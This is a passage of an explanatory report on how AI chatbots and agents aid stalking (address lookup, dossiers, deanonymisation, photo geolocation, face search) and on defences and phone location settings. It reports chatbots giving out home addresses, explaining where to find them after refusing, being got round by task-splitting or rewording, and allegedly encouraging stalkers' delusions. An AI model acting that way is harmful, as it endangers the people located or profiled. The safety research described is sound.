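A chatbot with web search can give an address that its language model has not memorised. Its software turns the user's request into search queries, fetches some of the resulting pages and adds their text to the model's input. The model then uses that text to write its answer. If one of the pages is a people-search profile, the answer can include the address listed there. Sherman noted that screenshots from Futurism's test showed a data broker cited as the source of at least some of the home addresses.

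The model also helps pick the right entry on a people-search site. These sites have many old entries and many people with the same name, so a human visitor has to guess. A model can compare the entries with an employer's staff page, a school record or a social-media account, and keep the one whose age and town fit. Futurism's reporters thought Grok was remarkably good at this, but it still mixed people up in about a third of the tests. It also presented its findings in a way that seemed more authoritative than a messy list of search results.

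Anyone could have found or bought the addresses that Grok revealed, so the chatbot saves a determined stalker only five dollars and an evening. It makes more difference to someone who acts on impulse, such as a man enraged by a stranger's post, or who has never heard of people-search sites. It also changes who holds the evidence, because a broker has a payment record when it sells a profile but may never learn who asked when a chatbot reads its page.

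### EPIC's requests to chatbot companies

Sherman describes three ways AI companies can help people misuse brokers' data. Their chatbots can give out an address, they can explain where to find one, and the companies can lobby to keep the collection of public records legal. He asks the companies to invest in preventing the first two, but expects no progress on the third because they depend on collecting public web pages to train their models. He also wants regulators to issue guidelines and researchers to test more chatbots, including those made outside the United States.

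His brief test shows why the second problem is harder than the first. In January 2026 he asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find one. Both described the kinds of records and businesses that hold addresses, and warned against stalking. Gemini also named specific people-search sites, while ChatGPT did so only after a further question.

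Sherman had not named a target or given a reason, so the chatbots had little cause for suspicion. Any search engine would have given him similar information. But refusing to find an address and then explaining how to find it does little to protect the person who lives there. A chatbot could reasonably answer the same question with advice on how to pass on a message or have court papers delivered.

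### Dossiers on people who agreed to them

Grok answered in seconds, while *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, the December 2026 study by Paleka and colleagues, measured what an agent can find when it keeps searching. The agent started with a person's name and enough detail to rule out namesakes, then wrote a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. The sources included social media, public registers and commercial databases, some built from past data leaks, according to Antipov (2026) in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab.

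About 140 volunteers agreed to be investigated, and 89 of them read their whole dossier and answered questions about it. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. The researchers did not release the agent.

#### The comparison with private investigators

The researchers hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The questions concerned family, relationships, where the person lived and similar matters. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. Antipov gives the results:

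| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The 18-fold saving in the paper's abstract is the ratio of the first two costs, $284 ÷ $16. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

The rules favoured the agent, because the investigators could not interview anyone or visit a place. This is a serious handicap when looking for a home, since an investigator who knows where a woman works could otherwise wait outside and follow her. The test also had only seven subjects, so the percentages could shift considerably in a larger one.

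A stalker with one victim might not care about saving $268. But a human investigator can ask why he wants the address and refuse to help. In New Hampshire, *Remsburg* gives investigators a legal reason to do so. An agent that the stalker runs himself will ask only if its developer has trained or programmed it to.

#### Accuracy and errors

The volunteers rated their dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, yet 97% of them found at least one mistake. The two figures are compatible because a dossier contains so many statements. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of statements were false and another 2% or so were impossible to settle. If each statement in a dossier of 100 had an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error would be

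1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Some errors were comic. The agent mistook the family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. In another dossier it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating his achievements, which he said could end a career. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) that the volunteers judged 13% of the false statements they assessed capable of serious harm. Readers are likely to believe a false statement if the ones they have just checked were true.

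#### How the volunteers reacted

About 80% of the volunteers found at least one item that they thought extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. The agent compared the dates of two of one man's relationships and found that they overlapped. He confirmed that this revealed an affair he had thought "well hidden". Another volunteer's dossier described his father's disappearance, which most of his friends did not know about.

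The agent deduced one volunteer's home address from his email domain, which abbreviated the street and house number. He believed the address was not anywhere online and said the agent "must have puzzled it out by itself". If he was right, he had no listing that a people-search site could have deleted at his request.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier. At the investigators' rate, that would cost $2,160, about 22 times the agent's $100. This estimate is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, since most people don't know how long an investigation takes. The volunteers are better judges of the possible damage, which 27% of them rated as high.

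### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Someone who has fled an abusive partner may give up her social-media accounts and write only under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, which Lermen and colleagues published in February 2026, tested how well AI models connect pseudonymous accounts to real people. The researchers mention that a stalker might start from a known victim and look for her pseudonymous account. If he finds it, he may learn where she has gone from a complaint about a local bus or a new employer.

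For the main test with a web-searching agent, they needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, summarised what each had posted, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was

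226 ÷ (226 + 25) ≈ 90%.

Its recall, the share of all 338 people whom it named correctly, was 67%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, precision ranged from 72% to 90% and recall from 25% to 52%.

The agent did less well on material that had been published without names. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 of them who had discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, although they could not be certain. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22.

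The researchers also built a system that compares two large collections of accounts. A language model extracts facts from the posts, and software shortlists the most similar profiles. In a reasoning stage, a model then picks the best match and rates how likely it is to be correct. At a required precision of 99%, the system matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 4.4% without the reasoning stage and 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. The full system matched only 2.8% of people across Reddit's film forums.

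The success on Hacker News is partly due to the choice of test subjects, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages and, as the researchers acknowledge, were not trying to hide. In most of these comparisons, every account also had a true match among the candidates. A stalker searching for his victim's account can't know that she has one, and if she doesn't, any match he finds will belong to a stranger.

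*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a person's full name and their employer or university, then finds further facts about them. It built profiles in under ten minutes and for less than $3 a person, and more than 90% of the facts in them were correct. A home address could fall into any of the paper's three categories of personal facts: those a page states outright, those a reader can infer from a single text, and those that emerge only from combining several sources.

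| Study | Starting point | Correct among what the agent reported | Found among what it looked for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Name and distinguishing details | about 95% of statements in 20 dossiers | 78% of 88 questions | about $100 a dossier; $70 a person for the questions |
| Lermen and colleagues | Posts with the name removed | 90% of names | 67% of 338 people | $1–$4 a person |
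| Chen and colleagues | Name and employer or university | over 90% of facts | no comparable figure | under $3 a person |

The rates in the last column are for different tasks: producing a name, a short profile or a long dossier. Recall has no obvious meaning for a profile, because nobody has a complete list of the facts about a person. A woman who has changed her job, town and friends leaves less material than a scientist with a university page, so these rates probably overstate an agent's chances of finding her.

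### Chatbots that encourage a stalker

A chatbot can also contribute to stalking by encouraging the stalker, even if it doesn't find anyone's address. In December 2025 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted Brett Dadig, a podcaster, for allegedly stalking and threatening more than ten women. Prosecutors allege that he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend, and that it encouraged him to continue his podcast because hostile attention would help him. The allegations about ChatGPT don't involve finding addresses. He had allegedly come across many of the women at gyms, so he already knew where to find them.

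In a complaint filed in California in 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions while he was stalking her. She also alleges that OpenAI ignored three warnings about him, including one from its own safety system.

An indictment and a civil complaint each contain one side's allegations, which are not proof. Even if every allegation is true, neither case shows that a stalker used a chatbot to locate a victim. Futurism's test showed that Grok gave out correct addresses, but the requests came from reporters rather than stalkers.

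The difference affects which safeguard would help. A filter that blocks requests for addresses doesn't help when a man already knows where the woman lives and asks the chatbot whether she secretly loves him. In that case, the model has to stop agreeing with him, and the company has to notice that his conversations are becoming dangerous.

### Refusals and their limits

Refusing is the easiest safeguard for an AI company to add, and it was the difference between Grok and its rivals in Futurism's test. After volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues read their own dossiers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile a person and only 14% thought they should usually help, according to 爱范儿. The researchers want AI companies to test models for intrusive investigations of ordinary people before release, as they already do for cyberattacks.

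A chatbot that refuses part of a request can still give the user a method. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes 17 requests that involved targeting individuals. For one, ChatGPT explained in general terms how to combine records to infer where a woman lived and what her daily routine was. For another, it outlined how to classify people by their politics but declined to write the program.

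A user can also hide the purpose by splitting the work into tasks that each look harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse them. A researcher named Li identified six of the interviewed scientists this way before Lermen and colleagues studied the same transcripts. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used worked without this disguise, although some of the 22 cases it left unanswered were refusals.

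Blanket refusals would also block legitimate searches. A woman may want to know what her former husband could find out about her, and Chen and colleagues present their agent as a tool for such checks. A chatbot can't easily tell whether she or her former husband is typing her name. A company could ask for proof of identity before running the search, but it would then hold another sensitive record about her.

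### Watching accounts for signs of stalking

One question about a woman's address is ambiguous, but thirty questions over a month about her new job, her car and when she goes to the gym are much less ambiguous. A chatbot company can detect this pattern only if it monitors accounts across conversations. It can then suspend the user's account or, in an emergency, call the police. The police could also use its logs as evidence, which makes a commercial chatbot riskier for a stalker than an anonymous web search.

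Monitoring only helps if somebody acts on the warning, and the Doe complaint alleges a failure to act. If the allegation is right, better detection would have changed little. Monitoring also requires the company to read, or let software read, conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages and fears. A victim's questions to a chatbot about her stalker's movements may look much like the stalker's own questions. A banned user can also open an account with another company that doesn't know about the first account.

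Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids monitoring and can alter the model to remove its refusals. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) simulated romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to be in love with the victim. The safeguards of the leading commercial models worked, and very small models were not capable enough. Medium-sized open models complied and were capable enough, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%.

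Looking up an address differs from running a scam, whose success depends on conversation rather than search. But Wen and Li's test showed that some open-weight models already identify people well. Commercial safeguards will therefore mainly deter stalkers who lack the skill or patience to set up their own agent. That may be most stalkers, since an angry former partner is more likely to open the chatbot on his phone than to configure a server.

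### Removing the pages that agents read

Removing an address from the web works against every AI model, and against a man with a search engine, because neither can find an address that is no longer there. If the people-search sites behind Grok's answers had deleted a woman's profile, the chatbot would have had to find her address elsewhere and might have failed. Legal deletion rights are therefore useful against AI agents, even though legislators wrote many of them with human searchers in mind.

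Removing personal information from the internet is slow and rarely complete. Copies of a deleted profile can remain on other sites, and a woman can't delete her entry in the property register or a birthday post her brother wrote. Chen and colleagues found that AI search tools on social platforms often kept showing profiles of people, sometimes with phone numbers, after those people had deleted the original posts. They reported the problem to the platforms. Some did not reply, and only one indicated that it planned to act.

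Planting false information protects people less well than deleting real information. Before the agent investigated him, one volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues planted decoys, including a wrong home town, a changed birth year and a research paper that thanked an invented girlfriend. 爱范儿 reports that the agent recognised the deliberate confusion and described it in the dossier. The agent used an extra 5% of its budget to check the girlfriend.

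## Finding a place or a person from a photograph

A woman who has removed her address from the web may still post photographs that show where she lives. A phone can store its coordinates in each photo file, along with the time and the camera model. Deleting this information, called metadata, doesn't change the picture, and a street sign or a row of shops may be enough to show where it was taken. In October 2019 The Times reported that a stalker had found a Japanese singer's address by comparing reflections in her eyes in her selfies with street images online. Vision-language models can now do much of the work of locating a picture for anyone who uploads one.

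### How a model places a picture

Some clues narrow the search only to a region, while others can narrow it to a street. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined how Google's Gemini 3 Flash explained its correct answers. When the model placed a photograph within 1 km, its explanation cited a sign in 69% of cases, small street fixtures in 66% and building style in 56%. When it got only the region right, its explanation mostly cited the type of landscape, the plants and the climate. These explanations may leave out clues that the model used, but the pattern makes sense because the same plants can grow across a large area.

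The model combines clues by looking for a place that fits them all. In one example, a photograph showed two shop signs clearly and a third faintly. Each chain has branches in many places, but the model found a shopping district in Austin, Texas, with all three. It also suggested which apartment building the photograph was taken from, because the picture looked down from an upper floor. Someone who posts the view from her window risks revealing her building in the same way.

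### The California photographs

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested models on the kind of picture that people post from their daily lives. They took 500 photographs in California with iPhones and sorted most of them into three levels of risk:

- **Level 1:** an identifiable person away from home.
- **Level 2:** a home or its immediate surroundings, with no identifiable person.
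- **Level 3:** an identifiable person at home.

A separate group of 46 "mirror" pictures, inspired by the singer's case, revealed the place mainly through reflections. The researchers compared 13 models with 268 people who could search the web but had little or no experience of working out where photographs were taken. The table shows three of the models.

| | Photographs answered | Median error | Within 564 metres, of all photographs |
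|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6% |
| People | 99% | 37 km | 6% |

The median error leaves out unanswered photographs, so GPT-4o scores best on it even though it rarely answered. The last column is a fairer measure, and uses the radius in California's legal definition of precise geolocation, which gives a circle of one square kilometre. The two strongest models located about three times as many photographs to within that radius as people did.

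Pictures of homes were harder to place than pictures of people elsewhere. On average across the models, the share of pictures placed within 564 metres of the correct location fell by 11 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by another three from level 2 to level 3. The share was under 4% for the mirror pictures.

The researchers deliberately included details such as house numbers and licence plates, which may have made their photographs easier to place than most. But the models had no tools in the main test. When the researchers let OpenAI's o3 zoom in on a small set of difficult pictures and search the web, its median error fell from 64 km to 27 km.

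### Street, city or country

In February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International and three universities published *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report on these risks. It warns that most people don't know that widely available AI tools can work out where their photographs were taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes the university researchers' earlier tests of 25 models. The newest large comparison is *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from November.

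| Photographs | Model | Within 1 km | City | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mixed sets (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 61% of pictures like social-media posts, 19–23% of Flickr pictures | 37% | 77% |
| 525 outdoor pictures without landmarks (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 58% | 79% within 200 km |
| 4,536 Flickr pictures (Jiang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 41% | 70% |
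| 5,000 street-view pictures (Jiang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 16% | 66% |

In the first row, the city and country figures count correct names and are averaged over all four sets. In the other rows, "city" means within 25 km, and "country" means within 750 km for the Flickr pictures and the correct country for the street views.

The 61% comes from a set in which about 85% of the pictures contain text, such as a shop name. For pictures with fewer such clues, a quarter is a more realistic figure. The 7% for street views is probably too high, because a model could read the coordinates printed on 274 of those pictures.

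The method also affects accuracy. GPT-5-mini placed 8% of Shi's photographs within 1 km of where they were taken when asked directly, but 17% when it first listed the clues and then used web searches to narrow the location from country to street.

Researchers often call an error of up to 1 km "street level", but a circle with that radius covers about three square kilometres and can contain thousands of homes. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 7.5% of the Flickr pictures within 100 metres and only 0.55%, about 25 of 4,536, within 10 metres. A stranger will therefore seldom be able to find someone's home from one photograph.

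Several photographs can reveal more. If each of five pictures had an independent 24% chance of landing within 1 km, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.76⁵ ≈ 75%.

The stalker would still have to work out which of the five guesses was right, though two matching guesses would be a strong hint. A former partner may need only the name of a town, because he already knows what work his victim does and which school her child would attend.

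A photographer's older pictures can also help to place a new one. Jiang and colleagues tested GeoRanker, a specialised program that searches for similar pictures among millions with known locations. It placed 33% of the Flickr photographs within 1 km, but only 12% after the researchers removed other pictures by the same photographers. When they instead removed the same number of pictures mostly at random, it placed 25%. The program had therefore partly relied on the photographer's habits and usual places. If someone starts deleting coordinates from their pictures today, years of older pictures may still help to locate the new ones.

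The best human players still beat AI models at guessing locations around the world. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 42 championship rounds of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street view is. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Those scores correspond to errors of about 207 km and 70 km, so even a champion's typical guess is too far off to help find a house.

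### From a face to a name

A man who has photographed a stranger on a train can use face search to find her name. The software finds the face in the picture, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. The network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. The service has already made such a list for every face in its index, so it only has to find the lists closest to the new one.

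With invented lists of three numbers, the search would look like this:

| Picture | List | Distance from the uploaded face |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded face | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | – |
| Face on a company's staff page | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Face in a race report | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.07 |

The staff page is the likely match, and the text beside the picture gives the name. Errors are likely because the index is so large. If the software wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million, a search of a billion faces would still return about 1,000 false matches. Services therefore rank their results and let the user choose, and a stalker may choose a lookalike.

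Several websites let anyone with a photograph search for a face. In 2022 The New York Times tried one on a dozen of its own journalists, with their consent, and it found pictures of every one of them, including some they had never seen. In 2024, 404 Media reported that two Harvard students had connected a pair of camera glasses to a face-search site, a language model and people-search sites. Their video showed them learning strangers' names within moments of meeting them, and in some cases addresses and phone numbers. It did not show how often the system failed. The students did not release their program, but the glasses, the language model and the search sites were already available to the public.

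Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, is testing a tool that would automate the research that follows a face match. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, a September 2026 Gulf News article by Lacsina that draws on reporting by WIRED, describes the prototype, InquiryIQ, which takes a possible identification and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social-media accounts and associates. Clearview says it has not released the tool to police, that a human would have to verify the results, and that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found something.

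That record would help catch an officer who looked up a former girlfriend, but only if someone checked it. Restricting the tool to police would not rule out such misuse, as the Missouri sheriff's phone lookups showed. A mistaken match would also be harder to spot once an agent had added true facts about the wrong woman.

### What each defence achieves

**Deleting metadata** is worth doing because stored coordinates can identify a specific building. The models in the tests above worked from the picture alone, so their results show how much risk remains after the metadata is gone.

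**Altering the picture** gives mixed results. In a small test, Luo and colleagues blurred the revealing details by hand. The share of pictures that o3 placed within 564 metres fell from 47% to 7%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell only from 50% to 25%. Cropping out a sign should work much as blurring it does. Random noise was less reliable. In one picture, moderate noise made o3 misread two street names and guess wrongly, but with more noise it ignored the signs and used other clues, and its accuracy partly recovered.

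Shi and colleagues compared several kinds of editing on their 525 photographs, with GPT-5-mini as the attacker:

| Defence | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing clues | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| General editing by an image model | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| Replacing a few clues with false ones | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing clues barely changed city-level accuracy, because the remaining buildings and plants still pointed to the right area. The last method, GeoShift, works better because it points the model to a plausible wrong location. It picks a distant place with similar scenery, then changes about three details in the picture to match it. Each photograph took about 36 seconds and cost about six cents. GeoShift cut the share of photographs that Gemini 3 Flash located to within 1 km from 26% to 4%.

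GeoShift has a drawback for honest users because the published picture shows things that were not there. The tested version also sends the original photograph to an AI company. GeoShift can't protect pictures that a stalker has already saved.

**Refusals** depend on the model and on how it is instructed. Luo and colleagues told three models to decline requests that would expose someone's location. The table gives the share of photographs that each model answered before and after the instruction:

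| Model | Person at home | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88% → 0% | 100% → 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% → 10% | 98% → 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 54% | 98% → 98% |

The model that protected people best also refused most of the harmless requests. Llama Guard 4, a separate model meant to flag unsafe requests, classified every photograph as safe. Rewording a request can also get an answer from a model that usually declines. When the request was worded differently, Claude Opus 4 answered for 94% of the photographs for which it had previously given no usable address.

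**Biometric privacy law** applies to face search but not to models that recognise streets. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under that law by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private buyers anywhere in the United States. The settlement keeps the largest known index away from most stalkers, but it does not bind the public face-search sites.

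Enforcement across borders is slow. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and the company was still fighting the fine more than four years later, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. British law can apply to a foreign company if it monitors people's behaviour, among other grounds, and Clearview argues that its technology does not. It also says that an order to delete data could end its business. Deletion matters more than a fine to the people in the index, because they can't change their faces the way they can change an address or phone number.

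### Journalists and missing children

Journalists work out where photographs were taken to check whether a picture of an attack or a protest shows what its caption says. Their experience suggests newer models are not always better at this. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported on a comparison of chatbots in which Google's AI Mode did best overall. Given a photograph of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, OpenAI's older o4-mini-high named the right street, while GPT-5 chose the wrong country.

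Police use face search to look for missing people. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six Clearview accounts for such investigations. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) describes an operation that located 34 missing children and teenagers. The company benefits from publicising this result. The figure also covers the whole operation, so it does not show how many of these young people the police would have missed without face search.

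A ban on face-search sites open to the public would still allow these police searches. Photo geolocation is harder to restrict this way because journalists and stalkers use the same general-purpose chatbots. A company could offer street-level answers only to verified newsrooms, but this would exclude the many volunteers who check war photographs, and a stalker could switch to an open-weight model.

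## Phone settings and advertising code that limit collection

People seldom see what data the apps on their phones send. iPhones and Android phones have settings that limit this data, but they apply to an app as a whole, and the app may contain advertising code that its user has never heard of. EFF published an audit of such code in August 2026.

### Four SDKs that share location by default

Two EFF technologists read the public developer documentation for dozens of widely used advertising SDKs. They highlighted four that collect location for advertising whenever the app has location permission, unless the developer turns this off.

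| SDK | Reach, according to its maker | What the maker told developers |
|---|---|---|
| InMobi | over 2 billion users | Ads with location usually earn more, so ask users for precise location |
| BidMachine | over 600 million users | The SDK can track location to "serve better ads" |
| HyBid, from Verve | over 1.5 billion users | Location is on by default, and adding location permission can raise income |
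| Petal Ads, from Huawei | over 85,000 apps | Get location permission to earn more; the off switch appears at the end of a separate guide |

Advertisers may bid more for ad space if they know where the phone is, so both the SDK's maker and the app's developer gain from sharing location. InMobi also encouraged developers to request Wi-Fi information, which can reveal a phone's location too. In 2016 the company had settled FTC charges that it bypassed people's location permissions by using Wi-Fi data to track them.

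BidMachine had told developers that its SDK did not collect precise location. EFF tested this by recording the traffic from QR Scanner and GPS Speedometer, two Android apps that contained the SDK, and found that both sent exact coordinates to BidMachine. The apps have more than 60 million downloads combined. Neither showed a notice or asked for consent before sharing the coordinates, and neither app's Google Play page listed location among the data the app might share.

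BidMachine corrected its instructions after EFF contacted it, but kept the default and still did not explain how to switch it off. It replied that it could get a location only if the user had given the app permission, and that developers were responsible for consent. It is true that the app needs permission, but a speedometer app cannot work without precise location, and its user cannot allow the app to use it while refusing BidMachine.

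Verve replied that its SDK uses only a rough position from the phone's network, and makes it less precise before processing it. The SDK's code is public, so EFF could confirm that it rounds coordinates to two decimal places. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 km, so rounding moves a position by up to about 560 metres north or south. Reports from a home nearly always round to the same point, so averaging many of them would not reveal the house, although it can when positions are obscured with random noise. EFF reported no reply from InMobi or Huawei.

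Reading an SDK's instructions can show its default setting, but not how many developers changed it or how often the SDK sends a position. The BidMachine test shows that the instructions can also be wrong. That test covered one SDK in two apps, and it could not show who received the coordinates after BidMachine did.

Pixalate (2026), a company that sells advertising-fraud detection, examined the code of 698 SDKs. It flagged more than 60 that were built to send out precise location and for which it found no disclosure. The code shows what an SDK can do, but the developer of a particular app may have switched the function off.

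### What a permission for each SDK would change

An SDK runs as part of the app, and Android cannot distinguish the SDK's location requests from those of the developer's own code, so one permission covers both. Girish and colleagues want Android to run SDKs in a sandbox, a closed-off area with its own permissions. A user could then share her location with a weather app without also sharing it with the app's advertising SDK.

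This would prevent the sharing that EFF found, in which an app sends out location without its developer intending it. A developer who wanted the money could still pass the coordinates to the SDK or sell them from the company's own server. SDKs in the same app can also obtain data from one another. Of the 52 SDKs that Girish and colleagues studied, 28 played a key part in such exchanges.

With separate permissions, users might also have to answer a question for each SDK, and someone who gets ten questions might approve them all to see the forecast. Most of these questions would be unnecessary if phones denied location to advertising SDKs unless the user turned it on.

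### Approximate and temporary location

iPhones and Android phones let a user give an app only an approximate location. This prevents the most dangerous sharing through SDKs and ad auctions, because the app has no exact coordinates to pass on. It also limits what the app's owner can sell.

An approximate position hides someone better where more people live. Android used to place the phone in a fixed grid of squares 2 km wide. Such a square holds 40,000 people in a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, but only eight in countryside with two per square kilometre. In *Redefining Location Privacy*, Clifford and Rulhania (2026) of Google announced that Android 17 would use larger areas where fewer people live. This protects a single position better than a long trace, which can remain unique even when its positions are blurred.

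A user can also let an app see her location only while she is using it, or only once. This stops the app from tracking her in the background all day. Someone who checks the weather in bed every morning and night would reveal only two positions a day, but both would be at her home, and after a month the app would have collected about 60 of them.

Android 17 makes one-time access easier by letting apps include a location button. Tapping it gives the app the phone's precise location for that session only. Google Play requires the button in apps written for Android 17 or later if this kind of access is enough for all their location features, according to Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button*. On earlier versions of Android, the button opens the usual permission prompt.

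Android 17 also shows an indicator whenever an app that isn't part of the system reads the location. The user can tap it to see a list of the apps that did so recently and change their permissions. She might find a flashlight app that doesn't need her location. But the list names only apps, so it would not have revealed BidMachine inside the speedometer app.

All these controls are weaker on older phones. Girish and colleagues found SDKs that bypassed the permissions for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth scanning by exploiting flaws in phones without security updates. In January 2025 over 41% of Android devices ran version 12 or earlier.

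### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros in place of the advertising ID (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*). Users can also refuse all apps at once in the settings. Either way, bidders in an advertising auction see the zeros and can't use the ID to match the phone to a profile.

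When a user refuses tracking, the iPhone gives the app an advertising identifier made up only of zeros. Apple's rules also forbid the app to share her data with data brokers or use her hashed email address to track her across companies, and they make the developer responsible for every SDK in the app. But the phone enforces only the change to the identifier. An app with location permission can still read her coordinates and send them to its own server, where Apple cannot see what happens to them.

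The prompt cut the share of US users whom advertisers could track from 72.6% to 17.9%, according to an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that Rijo reports. In early figures, 11% to 15% of people agreed to be tracked, and that share has since risen somewhat.

These figures measure access to an identifier, so they don't show that apps collected three quarters less location data. However, Atlas estimated that it could locate a much smaller share of iPhones than of Android phones in brokers' data. The tracking prompt is a plausible reason for the gap, though the two kinds of phone also differ in other ways.

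In late October 2026, Apple released a new version of its tracking prompt for the European Union with iOS 27.2 (Tsai, 2026, *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*). Apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania have to use it, and apps elsewhere in the EU may. Apple's sample screen asks to "link your app activity" with other companies' data instead of asking to "track" (Rijo, 2026, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*). The refusal button now reads "Reject" instead of "Ask App Not to Track".

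The sample also mentions that the app may share information with data brokers, which is more informative about the risk than the word "track" was. But apps throughout the EU are now allowed to ask again a year after a refusal. Someone who is hiding has to refuse each app every year or turn off all such requests in the settings.

### Deleting the advertising ID

Android gives every phone an advertising ID, which the owner can delete. Apps that request the ID then receive only zeros, as they do on an iPhone whose owner has refused tracking. Deleting the ID affects every app and SDK on the phone, so a data broker can no longer use it to link new records to each other or to a name.

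Deleting the advertising ID does not affect records that companies have already collected under it. As with a reset, an SDK may also 
connect new records to the old ID through a permanent identifier. Deletion also doesn't stop the collection of coordinates, which can be enough to identify a person without an ID, as they were in the New York Times file.

### Fingerprints and IP addresses

Companies can also recognise a phone without any ID. Device fingerprinting combines ordinary details, such as the model, the system version and the settings, until few other phones match. Suppose that one phone in 200 is a certain model, one in 10 has its system version and one in 25 has the same settings. If these details are independent, one phone in

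200 × 10 × 25 = 50,000

has all three. In a country with 100 million phones, about 2,000 would match. If five phones share a home's IP address, adding that address would almost certainly leave only one.

Apple forbids fingerprinting, which identifies a phone by details such as its screen size and language, even if the user has agreed to tracking. AdExchanger's *It's Time For Apple To Stop Pointing Fingers At And Start Enforcing* reported a speech in which an Apple employee said this clearly, but it called for an end to the "honor system". The ban is hard to enforce because apps need some of these details to fit the screen and use the right language.

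Berke, Tuncay and two other Google researchers surveyed 246 Android developers for *Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness to Reduce* (2026). About 17% said their own app or SDK fingerprinted users, and another 18% said that another company's code in their product did. Of the 18 developers who mainly worked on SDKs, seven said their SDK did so directly. The true shares could be higher, because developers had a reason to play down the practice to Google, which runs the app store.

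Berke and colleagues also described a possible rule that would require developers to declare why they read information that could be used for fingerprinting. Apple already has a similar rule. About 89% of the developers supported the idea, but fewer than half of all the developers wanted it to be compulsory. A voluntary declaration would do little to stop developers who profit from fingerprinting.

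None of the settings above hides the phone's IP address. A VPN replaces that address by sending the phone's traffic through another server, but it does not remove coordinates from the traffic.

### Google's location history moves to the phone

Google's Timeline, formerly called Location History, is an optional record of the places a phone has been. Google used to store these records on its servers, but in December 2023 it announced that it would keep them on users' phones and delete entries after three months by default. Users can still store an encrypted backup with Google.

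Storing Timeline on the phone removes a central store that the police could ask Google to search and that a hacker could try to steal. It also stops a former partner who knows a woman's Google password from reading her Timeline in a web browser, though he may still see it if he has her unlocked phone. Weather apps, advertising auctions and carriers still collect their own records.

### The advertisers' case and the power of defaults

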